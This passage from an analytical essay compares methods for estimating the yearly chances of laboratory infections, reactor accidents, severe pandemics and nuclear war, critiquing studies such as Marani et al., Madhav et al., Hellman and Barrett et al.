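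| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier divides by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Many workers in the original data already had vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Many workers in the original data already had prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated, treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Closer to 5 to 8, and only if someone detects the infection in time |
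| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and some infections go unnoticed |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

Together these divide the risk by almost three million. Fouchier concluded that an infection among the ten people with access to his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

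Counting only viruses, like counting only the years since 1991 for nuclear war, leaves data that are more relevant but contain no events. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that a count of zero shows only that the rate is probably below three divided by the number of laboratory-years. That limit is 0.15%, not far below their own rate of 0.2%, and it should be higher because some of the laboratories did not work with viruses.

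Fouchier is right that an average over all laboratories could overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. But multiplying the factors assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an unnoticed infection would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine. If one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed, those two measures together can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, however well each works. An accident can also bypass a laboratory's safeguards entirely. In three CDC incidents that became public in 2014, staff sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless or not knowing it was contaminated. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) accepted that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis.

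Official estimates can change just as much. Klotz and Sylvester describe two US government assessments of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. The first estimated about a 70% chance of a release that infects animals over 50 years. The revised assessment estimated 0.11%, which implies a yearly rate about a thousand times lower. The National Research Council reviewed both and said the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

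### Accidents that nobody reports

Even a well-chosen exposure can't correct for missing accidents. The number in a record is

recorded accidents = true rate × exposure × share reported

If laboratories report one infection in five, the true rate is five times the recorded one. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list 71 accidents and deliberate exposures involving dangerous pathogens. An earlier review that searched only the medical literature had found three of them. Manheim and Lewis treat their list as a lower bound, partly because workers fear blame and laboratories fear losing money. Blood tests have also revealed past infections in laboratory workers with no known accident. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, note that high-containment laboratories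 still don't routinely test staff without symptoms, so nobody knows what share of infections goes unreported.

Records kept under different rules can give very different estimates of risk. For *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), Klotz obtained 128 incident reports that laboratories had sent to the US National Institutes of Health between 2004 and 2017. These reports implied a chance of release five to ten times as high as the CDC data did. Tuberculosis may explain some of the gap, because it spreads easily through the air and laboratories did not necessarily have to report it to the CDC program.

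As with outbreaks, a change in reporting can look like a change in the hazard. Most of the events on Manheim and Lewis's list happened after 2002. They think the scarcity of earlier ones probably reflects poor records, and many of the later ones are known only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested documents from universities. But research on possible bioterrorism agents also expanded after the anthrax attacks of 2001, so there may have been more accidents. The list has no yearly figures for exposure or for the share of events reported, so we can't use it to separate the two explanations.

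The problem gets worse when estimators extend American rates to the rest of the world. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a consultancy's estimate that accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of such research. The result is 0.016 to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four is exposure scaling, which assumes that research is equally safe in the United States and abroad. The doubling accounts for deliberate misuse, but a count of accidents provides no evidence about that risk.

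Some experts think existing data can't produce reliable figures for the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory, according to the science magazine Undark. That seems right for the final probability, but the data are more useful for an earlier step, infection in the laboratory. They show that infections do occur at high containment, and they make a rate far below 0.05% per laboratory-year hard to defend for BSL-3 laboratories in general.

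### Nuclear power accidents

These methods can work well when there is enough data, as there is for reactor accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* covers 174 accidents since 1946 and estimates the rate of those that cost at least $20 million. From 1980 to 2014 there were 61 such accidents in 13,892 reactor-years. Reactor-years are a good measure of exposure because every reactor is large, licensed and hard to hide. Adding half an event to the count changes the rate by less than 1%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

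The choice of years matters somewhat more, as four estimates from the study's data show.

| Method | Accidents per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Average, 1980 to 2014 | 0.44% |
| Average, 1990 to 2014 | 0.34% |
| Trend since 1970, value for 2014 | 0.18% |
| Trend since Chernobyl in 1986, value for 2014 | 0.27% |

The highest estimate of the accident rate is about two and a half times the lowest, and the study recommends 0.2 to 0.3% per reactor per year. The rate has fallen by about 5% a year since 1970, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 7%. Avenhaus and colleagues had to assume a yearly reduction in the risk of nuclear war, but the reduction for reactors can be estimated from accident data. With 388 reactors running in 2014, the recommended rate means about one accident a year, so a decade or two of new data could show whether that rate was badly wrong.

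Some nuclear experts object that the risk is unknowable because the industry learns from each accident. After Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, plants got control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, so they were no longer the same kind of plant. The study's answer is that insurers find stable patterns even though people and firms also learn from their losses. This is a good answer for reactors, because there have been enough accidents to check whether a pattern has held, but it would not help with nuclear war.

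Reactor-years are still an imperfect measure. The accident rate in North America was 0.74% a year, about three times that in Western Europe. North American plants may have been less safe, but the gap could also reflect the researchers' search of English-language newspapers, which could have missed more accidents elsewhere.

The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, perhaps because safety improved or because plants reported more small accidents. But the largest accidents became much more extreme. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost about $166 billion, close to 60% of the total for all 174 accidents. The study estimates a 0.5 to 1.3% chance of at least that much damage in a given year, depending on the accident rate and the model of the largest accidents. Someone who had combined the new, lower accident rate with the pattern of costs before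 1980 would have judged a disaster as expensive as Fukushima practically impossible.

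## Pandemic estimates that let the outbreak rate vary

Epidemics are far more common than nuclear wars, and written records of them go back centuries, so researchers can estimate how often they began in each period instead of assuming one rate for all of history. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 to estimate how severe epidemics tend to be. They combined the result with the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019 to estimate the present danger.

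### A fixed severity and a changing count

Marani and colleagues measured the severity of an epidemic by its intensity:

intensity = deaths / (world population × duration in years)

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people out of a world population of fewer than 2 billion, or 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. At today's population, that rate would mean about 47 million deaths a year.

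They assumed that the distribution of intensity has stayed the same since 1600. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events, which has a heavy tail like the one for war deaths. The chance that an epidemic reaches an intensity of at least i is

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 per thousand, which today means about 8,000 deaths a year. Only 182 of the 395 epidemics have a known death toll. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and Marani and colleagues relied on historical descriptions that suggest the remaining 105 were small. With these values, about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 influenza, and epidemics ten times as intense are about five times as rare.

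The number of epidemics per year can change. In a year with n epidemics, the chance that all of them stay below intensity i is (1 − H(i)) multiplied by itself n times. Averaging this over a 20-year window gives

yearly chance = 1 − average of (1 − H(i))^n

The chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is 0.35% in a year with one epidemic and 1.7% in a year with five. The recurrence time, or average wait between such events, is 1 divided by the yearly chance.

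The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the period, so the estimate depends heavily on which years are used. In the table below, the numbers of epidemics for 1918 and for 2000 to 2019 come from working backward through the formula.

| Period | Epidemics per year | Yearly chance of 1918 intensity | Recurrence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1918 | 1.6 | 0.55% | 181 years |
| Average, 1600 to 1945 | 1.1 | 0.40% | 250 years |
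| 2000 to 2019 | 0.33 | 0.11% | 877 years |

A conventional stationary model, which Marani and colleagues fitted for comparison, gives 235 years, close to the middle row. Letting the rate vary lowers the estimate of present risk to about a quarter of the stationary one, because the record has far fewer epidemics for 2000 to 2019 than for the years around 1918. Correcting for modern conditions can therefore lower the estimated risk of a pandemic, although people often assume it must raise it.

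Marani and colleagues give a 95% range of 730 to 1,081 years for the present recurrence time. They calculated it by randomly changing each historical intensity by up to 50%, so it does not account for chance in the recent count. The 877-year estimate implies only about six epidemics in two decades. A count of six is compatible with true rates from about a third to about twice the observed one, which would put the recurrence time between roughly 400 and 2,400 years.

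### The 2023 correction

The figures above are the corrected ones. In March 2023, the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, which lowered most of the estimated risks by half or more.

| Estimate | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence of 1918 intensity, around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| Recurrence of 1918 intensity, 2000 to 2019 | 400 years | 877 years |
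| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |
| Recurrence of COVID-19 as observed | 59 years | 129 years |
| Recurrence of COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of the eightfold event in a 100-year lifetime | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 76% | 44% |

The corrected abstract gives 879 years instead of 877, a trivial difference. More seriously, the summary box on the first page still gives the old lifetime chance of 38%. The copy of Marani and colleagues' paper in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research, still has the original figures throughout.

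The summary box also misdescribes the 38% as the chance of living through a pandemic "similar to COVID-19", when it was calculated for a pandemic with eight times as many deaths. Marani and colleagues chose that multiple because modeling suggested that, without lockdowns and other controls, some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths. For a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected recurrence time of 129 years implies a lifetime chance of about 54%. Replacing the 38% with 17% but keeping the description would therefore understate the risk of another COVID-19 by a factor of three.

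### Severity without modern medicine

Marani and colleagues left every epidemic after 1945 out of their severity data because they wanted to know how diseases behave when no vaccine or effective treatment stops them, and it is often hard to tell how a modern epidemic ended. They also excluded diseases that were still spreading, including HIV and COVID-19.

These are reasonable choices for studying untreated disease, but a forecast of deaths also needs to allow for treatment. If medicine has halved the intensity of a typical epidemic, the recurrence time of a pandemic like that of 1918 rises from 877 years to about 1,400. If medicine has cut intensity by 80%, it rises to about 2,800. Faster travel could have the opposite effect by letting an epidemic reach more of the world in a year. If travel has doubled intensity, the recurrence time falls to about 530 years. The data from before 1945 cannot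 show which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

Incomplete records also make extreme epidemics look too common, because chroniclers were more likely to write down a great plague than a minor outbreak. Marani and colleagues argue that changes in monitoring mostly affect the early part of the record and leave the estimates for recent decades intact. That is true of the recent count, but they multiply it by a severity distribution that comes from the old records. If those records missed as many small epidemics as the total number of epidemics they included, the true share of epidemics that became extreme is half the estimate, and the present recurrence time doubles to about 1,750 years.

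### A tripling borrowed from other research

Marani and colleagues also estimate the risk if new diseases emerge three times as often. The recurrence time of a pandemic like that of 1918 would then be 292 years, still longer than the 235 years in the stationary model.

They call a tripling consistent with recent changes and cite Jones and colleagues (2008). *Global trends in emerging infectious diseases*, the paper they cite, lists 335 cases since 1940 of an infectious disease appearing in people for the first time. According to *Global Emerging Pathogens, Poverty and Vulnerability*, the number rose from just over 20 in the 1940s to nearly 100 in the 1980s, a peak associated with HIV/AIDS, then fell to about 80 in the 1990s.

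Critics have questioned both what the list includes and what people conclude from it. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* points out that 64 of the 335 entries are cases of drug resistance, including seven forms of a single resistant bacterium. Drug resistance matters for public health, but resistance to one more drug does not make a familiar germ a new source of pandemics. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* notes that one article cites Jones and colleagues for a steady rate of two new viruses a year over a century, while another cites them for an unprecedented rate of emergence. It interprets the data as showing only a modest rise in infections from wildlife, apart from a burst of bacterial diseases in the 1980s.

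Most new diseases infect few people, so the number that emerge could triple with little change in the number of large epidemics. Marani and colleagues assume that if disease emergence tripled, extreme epidemics would roughly triple too. But the epidemic rate in their own data fell by about four-fifths between the years around 1918 and 2000 to 2019, while the number of newly identified diseases grew for much of that time. The tripling is better understood as a scenario than as a forecast.

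### Spillovers since 1963

Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events*, looked for a trend in a much narrower set of outbreaks. They counted 75 spillovers of Ebola, Marburg, Nipah, Machupo and the original SARS virus from 1963 to 2019, which together killed about 17,200 people. They fitted a curve with constant percentage growth and found that outbreaks increased by 5% a year and deaths by 8.7%. If both trends continue, these viruses will cause four times as many outbreaks and 12 times as many deaths in 2050 as in 2020.

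The multiples for 2050 are very sensitive to the growth rate, because a small error compounds over 30 years.

| Trend | Yearly growth | 2050 compared with 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | 5.0% | 4.3 times |
| Outbreaks, 95% range | 3.2 to 6.8% | 2.6 to 7.1 times |
| Deaths | 8.7% | 12 times |
| Deaths, 95% range | 4.1 to 13.6% | 3.3 to 46 times |
| Deaths without the West African Ebola epidemic | 5.1% | 4.5 times |

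The last row weakens the claim that outbreaks are becoming more severe. The West African Ebola epidemic, which began in 2013, caused about two-thirds of the deaths in the data. Without it, deaths grew at almost the same rate as outbreaks, so deaths per outbreak barely changed. One very large epidemic near the end of a series could mean the danger has grown, but with a heavy-tailed distribution it could also be chance.

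The evidence that outbreaks are increasing is stronger because it does not depend on a single event. But the fitted curve looks odd over longer periods. It rises from about one outbreak every four years in 1963 to nearly four a year in 2019, and would reach about 17 a year in 2050. Extended backward, it gives a rate of one outbreak every 85 years in 1900. These viruses' animal hosts already lived near people then, so it seems more likely that doctors missed most outbreaks than that there were almost none.

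Meadows and colleagues left out COVID-19 because it was still going on and would have dominated the results. Adding one event to 75 would hardly change the trend in outbreaks. But COVID-19's 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022 are nearly 400 times the total for all the other outbreaks, so a trend in deaths that included it would mostly reflect the date of one pandemic. They call their estimate conservative partly because of this omission. However, it also leaves the data without any pandemic on the scale of 1918 or COVID-19. Even 12 times the 2020 level would be only about 20,000 deaths a year, so the trend is weak evidence about pandemics that could kill millions.

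### Better detection

Like counts of laboratory accidents, counts of outbreaks can rise because reporting improves. Meadows and colleagues therefore excluded influenza, because its surveillance had expanded so much; viruses that had killed fewer than 50 people, because laboratories might have missed them in the past; and viruses that cause many cases every year, because reporting of them varies widely. They also excluded viruses that insects or ticks carry, because these spill over differently.

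These rules reduce the bias but cannot remove it. Scientists identified Marburg in 1967, Ebola in 1976, Nipah in 1999 and SARS in 2003, so for much of the period nobody could have tested for most of the viruses in the data. An earlier Ebola outbreak in a remote village might have been recorded as malaria or yellow fever, or not at all.

Even a moderate improvement in detection would change the result. If the share of outbreaks detected rose from a quarter in 1963 to three-quarters in 2019, that alone would make the recorded number grow by about 2% a year. True outbreaks would then have grown by about 3% a year instead of 5%, and the 2050 level would be 2.4 times the 2020 level instead of 4.3 times.

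Researchers sometimes correct for reporting effort by counting scientific papers about each country, as Jones and colleagues did. *Global Distribution of Outbreaks of Water-Associated Infectious Diseases*, which uses the same approach, found that reported outbreaks and publications rose and fell closely together from 1991 to 2008. But outbreaks also lead scientists to write papers, so dividing by the number of papers could remove part of a real increase along with the bias.

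Counts of official reports have a different problem, because a single large outbreak can produce many reports. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* counts 127 influenza reports in 2009, the year of a pandemic. *The World Health Organization’s Disease Outbreak News* found no consistent rise or fall in the number of these reports over about 25 years, with yearly totals between 59 and 205. Outbreaks could still have become more frequent over that period, so this finding is only weak evidence against Meadows and colleagues.

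### Simulating next year

Another approach is to simulate pandemics under present conditions. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a Center for Global Development working paper, uses a model like those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Its main estimate is a 2 to 3% chance each year of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. The World Bank published a new version in September 2025 with the same main estimate.

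The model simulates next year 100,000 times. Each time, it draws the number of new outbreaks, then draws each outbreak's starting place and the traits of its virus, such as how easily it spreads and what share of patients it kills. It then tracks the infection day by day through thousands of local populations, using data on flights and commuting. Countries respond with distancing, quarantine and vaccines, at a speed that depends on how well prepared they are. In the simulations, a vaccine against a SARS-like virus arrives after 120 to 600 days.

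Madhav and colleagues ranked the 100,000 simulated years by deaths to estimate probabilities. The 1,000th worst year has about 68 million deaths, so the chance of a pandemic at least that bad in any given year is 1%. Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulation, but most years have very few deaths. Pandemics with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4% of simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths.

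This approach accounts for how modern travel, population and medicine affect an outbreak once it starts, which old death tolls cannot show. But it mostly keeps the historical rate at which outbreaks start. The technical annex to the World Bank volume, Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, explains that the modelers based the timing of outbreaks on historical data. In the model, new influenza pandemics start about every 30 years on average, or 3.3% a year, slightly less often than the five since 1900 would suggest. SARS-like viruses start an outbreak about every nine years.

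The model also relies on expert opinion where data were scarce. This was especially necessary for modeling the response to a pandemic, because only one influenza pandemic between 1980 and 2020 had tested how fast countries could detect a new strain and distribute a vaccine. The annex describes the timing of vaccines and other measures as strongly influential, but its table shows that how easily the virus spreads has a much larger effect. Outsiders cannot fully check the model because parts of the code and data belong to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where Meadows and colleagues worked.

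The main estimates assume the risk stays constant, although Madhav and colleagues think it is probably rising. To test this assumption, they let the yearly risk fall by 2% a year or rise by up to 5%, which is about the growth rate Meadows and colleagues found in spillovers. The chance of a pandemic that kills at least 25 million people within 25 years then ranges from 40% to 72%, compared with 48% if there is no trend. Over five years the range is only 12 to 13%, so the trend matters much less than the starting level for near-term forecasts.

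The model's starting level has changed a lot between versions. A 2021 working paper by some of the same researchers, whose results the Center for Global Development reproduced, predicted 3.7 million deaths from pandemic influenza and coronaviruses over the next decade, or about 370,000 a year. The current estimate of 2.5 million a year is almost seven times as high. Part of the increase probably comes from including deaths that health authorities never report, but the estimates also depend on modeling choices.

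*Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, a major health forecast, attributes the 2 to 3% estimate to extreme value theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating rare events from past data. That description fits Marani and colleagues' method much better, and it makes the estimate sound more directly based on the historical record than it is.

### Comparing the two estimates

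Marani et al. and Madhav et al. both try to correct for changed conditions but get very different results. The table below gives the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as the one in each row. Some entries are rough conversions, because one group measures deaths per year and the other total deaths.

| Pandemic | Marani and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, reported deaths | 0.8% | 2 to 3% |
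| COVID-19, estimated direct deaths in 2020 and 2021 | 0.4% | about 4% |
| 1918 influenza, with 32 million deaths | 0.1% | about 0.4% |

The second row uses 11 to 12 million deaths, about twice the number that countries reported for those two years. This is probably the fairest figure for comparing COVID-19 with older epidemics, because historians' death tolls for those also try to include unrecorded deaths. In this row, the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

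The annex puts the ten-year chance of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza at less than 1%, much lower than the table does. It compares the 1918 toll with only the simulated deaths that authorities would have reported. Since researchers reconstructed most of that toll long afterward, comparing it with all simulated deaths seems better and gives a ten-year chance of about 4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from which diseases each estimate covers. Marani and colleagues include epidemics of many diseases, such as plague, and most of those epidemics stayed small. The simulations for respiratory disease cover only influenza and coronaviruses, which can spread around the world through the air, so a typical simulated pandemic is far more dangerous. Neither estimate includes laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks.

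A simple count gives a rate between the two estimates. Since 1900, two respiratory pandemics, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, have killed at least as large a share of humanity as 10 million deaths would be today, a rate of 1.6% a year. If the true rate had been the 4.2% that Madhav and colleagues estimate, the expected number of such pandemics since 1900 would be about five, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 10%. The simulated rate is therefore higher than the historical rate, but the difference is too small to rule it out, even before allowing for the growth in travel.

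## Breaking nuclear war into steps

Madhav and colleagues could simulate pandemics because outbreaks are common and spread in ways researchers have studied. No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, but some of the steps toward such a war have happened many times, and a scenario chain makes use of them. Like the earlier formula for nuclear catastrophe, it multiplies the yearly rate of a triggering event, such as a crisis or a false alarm, by the probability of each later step given the steps before it.

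Hellman explains the idea with the supersonic airliner Concorde. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so a count of crashes gave a rate of zero. But its tires failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one failure in ten punctured a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, a burst tire ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chances of a fire and a crash. There is no comparable source for nuclear war, although Hellman suggests that war games, many of them secret, could provide some data.

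### A crisis over Cuba

In 2008 Hellman used a chain of steps to estimate the risk that a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

| Step | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a major crisis over Cuba | 0.06 a year | Three in 50 years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 0.33 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgment |
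| Its use leads to full-scale nuclear war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgment |

Multiplying the lowest values (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1) gives about 0.02% a year, and multiplying the highest gives about 0.5%. The chain covers only one route to war, so Hellman treats this range as a lower bound on the total risk.

Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* lists the three triggering events. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan threatened in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the United States later planned a missile defense system in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major Cuban crisis, a rate of one in three. Hellman considered whether this rate was now too high, since leaders might have learned from 1962, but he thought the two later events showed they had not learned enough.

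The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two escalation probabilities, because Hellman used a single crisis rate, 2% a year. Baum and colleagues argue that this rate needed a range too, since with slightly different luck there could have been no triggering events, or six. One crisis in 50 years is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from 0.05% to 11% a year. Using those limits instead of 2% would widen the final range to between 0.0005% and 2.8%. Past events therefore give imprecise estimates of two of the four numbers in the chain.

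Hellman based his estimate of the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use on the views of people who had managed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they did not know that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Those gaps in their knowledge are a good reason to raise their estimates, but they do not show that Hellman's minimum of 10% is right. Using Bundy's 1% instead would lower the bottom of Hellman's range to 0.002% a year.

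A single escalation probability may also not apply to every crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as sharing a common logic but disagree about what that logic is. One school holds that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level. If so, most crises would be much safer than Kennedy's odds suggest.

Hellman later put the combined chance of both escalation steps higher. In *CMC at 60* (2022), he estimates that a crisis like the one in 1962 has more than a 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war. With a crisis every 50 years, that gives more than 0.2% a year. But for a first estimate of the total risk, Hellman now prefers a simpler argument. He thinks 10% a year is too high and 0.1% is too low, since 0.1% would mean current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before failing. He therefore settles on roughly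 1%, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. This argument covers every route to war, but its case against 0.1% rests on a general impression of how dangerous the past has been.

### False alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch its missiles by mistake. They followed alarms up the American chain of command:

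1. **Missile display conference:** a satellite or radar detects a possible attack, and officers investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. **Threat assessment conference:** a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack. This happened six times in those seven years.
3. **Missile attack conference:** commanders have high confidence in the warning and brief the president. As far as the public knows, no American alarm has ever reached this stage.
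4. **Launch:** the president decides to fire before the incoming missiles arrive.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's procedures are similar. The closest known case to a missile attack conference came in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile and President Yeltsin had to consider a response.

In calm times, two kinds of sensor must agree before an alarm reaches the president. In a crisis, commanders already expect an attack, so one may be enough. A first-stage alarm could then become dangerous if officers did not explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues calculate the chance of that as

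P(unexplained) = exp(−time available / average time to explain an alarm)

Their central value for the average time needed to explain a false alarm is 3.5 minutes. If leaders have 16 minutes, about 1% of false alarms remain unexplained when time runs out. If a submarine close to the coast appears to have fired, leaders may have almost no time, and nearly every alarm remains unexplained. At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a three-week crisis would bring about eight first-stage alarms in each country. The expected number left unexplained would be 0.08 if leaders had 16 minutes to decide and about eight if they had none.

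There is almost no evidence about whether a leader would then launch. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updated on past cases. With n cases in which a leader faced a serious false alarm and did not launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They counted one such case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, which gives 33%, and none in a crisis, which gives 50%. These very high probabilities of starting a nuclear war by mistake mainly reflect the lack of data at this step, whereas the first step in the chain draws on roughly a thousand counted alarms.

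Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median result was a 0.9% yearly chance of a mistaken launch, the mean was about 2%, and 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. Both ranges are much wider than Hellman's, partly because Barrett and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the rates of crises and alarms as well as in the decision to launch.

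### Testing the 7% against history

The top of the range is hard to reconcile with the past if the risk has been constant. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, calculates that a 7% yearly risk would have produced at least one nuclear war in 70 years with 99% probability:

1 − (1 − 0.07)^70 ≈ 0.99

Barrett and colleagues made a similar check over a shorter period, because they assume that the warning systems and procedures in their model date from about 1975. Thirty-seven years without a war give an upper limit of about 8% a year at the 95% level. Their mean estimate of 2% is well below that limit, as they point out, but so are many other estimates. The 37 years are more useful for comparing values within their range, because a period that long without a war is about ten times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.9% as if it is 7%.

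Neither check rules out a recent rise, and nor does Hellman's argument against 10%. If the risk was 0.5% a year for 65 years and 7% for the last five, the chance of no war in all 70 would still be about 50%. But Barrett and colleagues' 7% assumes that conditions stayed much the same from 1975 to 2012, and a constant 7% would have meant a 93% chance of war in those years. Someone who believes the risk is 7% today needs to explain what has changed since 2012.

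### Changing one step

A scenario chain makes such an explanation easier to examine. Someone who agrees with Gross that the risk of nuclear war has doubled can specify whether crises have become more frequent, leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, or escalation harder to stop. If only the frequency of crises doubles, Hellman's estimate rises from between 0.02% and 0.5% a year to between 0.04% and 1%, and the top of the range is still 25 times the bottom.

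Barrett and colleagues used their model to test two policies. One is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which gives its leaders more time to investigate an alarm. The other is to take nuclear forces off alert half the time without letting the other side know when.

| Policy | Median yearly risk of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% |
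| Both countries move their submarines away | 0.3% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% |
| Both countries are off alert half the time | 0.5% |

These comparisons are probably more reliable than the 0.9% itself, because an error in the chance that a leader would launch affects every row. They still assume that a policy changes only the step it is meant to change. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country might make a surprise attack by exploiting the expectation that its submarines were far away.

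Several steps often change together. Baum and colleagues note that high tension makes crises and some kinds of false alarm more common, and makes leaders more likely to act on them. If worse relations raised each of Hellman's four numbers by 19%, the total risk would double. Someone who updated only the rate of crises would miss most of that increase.

The effect of fewer false alarms also depends on when the change happened. Suppose a country has had 32 threat assessment conferences since 1975 and none has reached the leader. With the same formula, 1/(n + 2), the next one has about a 3% chance of doing so. At 0.86 conferences a year, the yearly chance of a serious false alarm is 2.5%. If conferences had been half as common all along, the estimate would hardly change, at 2.4%, because officers would also have had half as many chances to show they could dismiss a false alarm. But if conferences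 became half as common only recently, all 32 past cases still count and the yearly chance falls to about 1.3%.

Nobody outside the military can tell which calculation is closer to the truth. The American alarm figures are more than 40 years old, and the command that runs the warning system has released none since the mid-1980s. Sensors, procedures and doctrine have since changed, and a model of the United States and Russia leaves out China, which now has its own early-warning satellites.

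The crisis rate may be just as outdated. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues thought their rate was probably too high because it came mostly from the Cold War, but they also warned that relations could get worse. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since weakened the case that the rate is too high.

### Sixty incidents and no estimate

Hellman's chain covers crises over Cuba, and Barrett and colleagues cover false alarms between two countries. Baum and colleagues tried to include every important route to nuclear war and arrived at 14 scenarios:

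- **Deliberate first strikes (six scenarios):** a state fights a conventional war directly, supports one side in another country's war, or faces a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate intentionally or unintentionally.
- **Nuclear explosions mistaken for an attack (four):** someone sets off a state's weapon without permission, a terrorist group detonates one it has built, or a weapon explodes by accident at home or abroad.
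- **False alarms (four):** operators misread a military exercise or a harmless event such as a rocket launch, or the alarm comes from human error or faulty equipment.

Baum and colleagues also listed 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and matched them to the scenarios. In principle, one could estimate the rate and escalation probability for each scenario, multiply them, and add the results. They declined to do so because the calculation would require judging how close each incident came to nuclear war, on which experts disagree. Any number they gave would have involved "considerable guesswork" and would probably have been badly wrong.

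The list is also too uneven to give reliable rates. Baum and colleagues expect that it includes a larger share of the conventional wars than of the incidents related to nuclear terrorism, and a larger share of American incidents than of those in more secretive countries. Some events are hard to classify, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which contained several incidents that could each have led to war by a different route.

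A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing judgment. The list has 59 incidents in about 72 years, excluding the Second World War.

| Average chance that an incident leads to nuclear war | Implied yearly rate | Chance that none of the 59 would |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 5% |

The absence of a nuclear war so far makes an average risk of 5% a year doubtful, but it is too little evidence to distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 1%.

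Adding more incidents to the list would not solve this. If the list were twice as long, the average incident would have to be about half as dangerous to fit the same record of no wars, and the upper limit on the yearly rate would hardly change. Near misses can narrow the estimate only if historians can work out how likely each one was to lead to war.

### Luck or working safeguards

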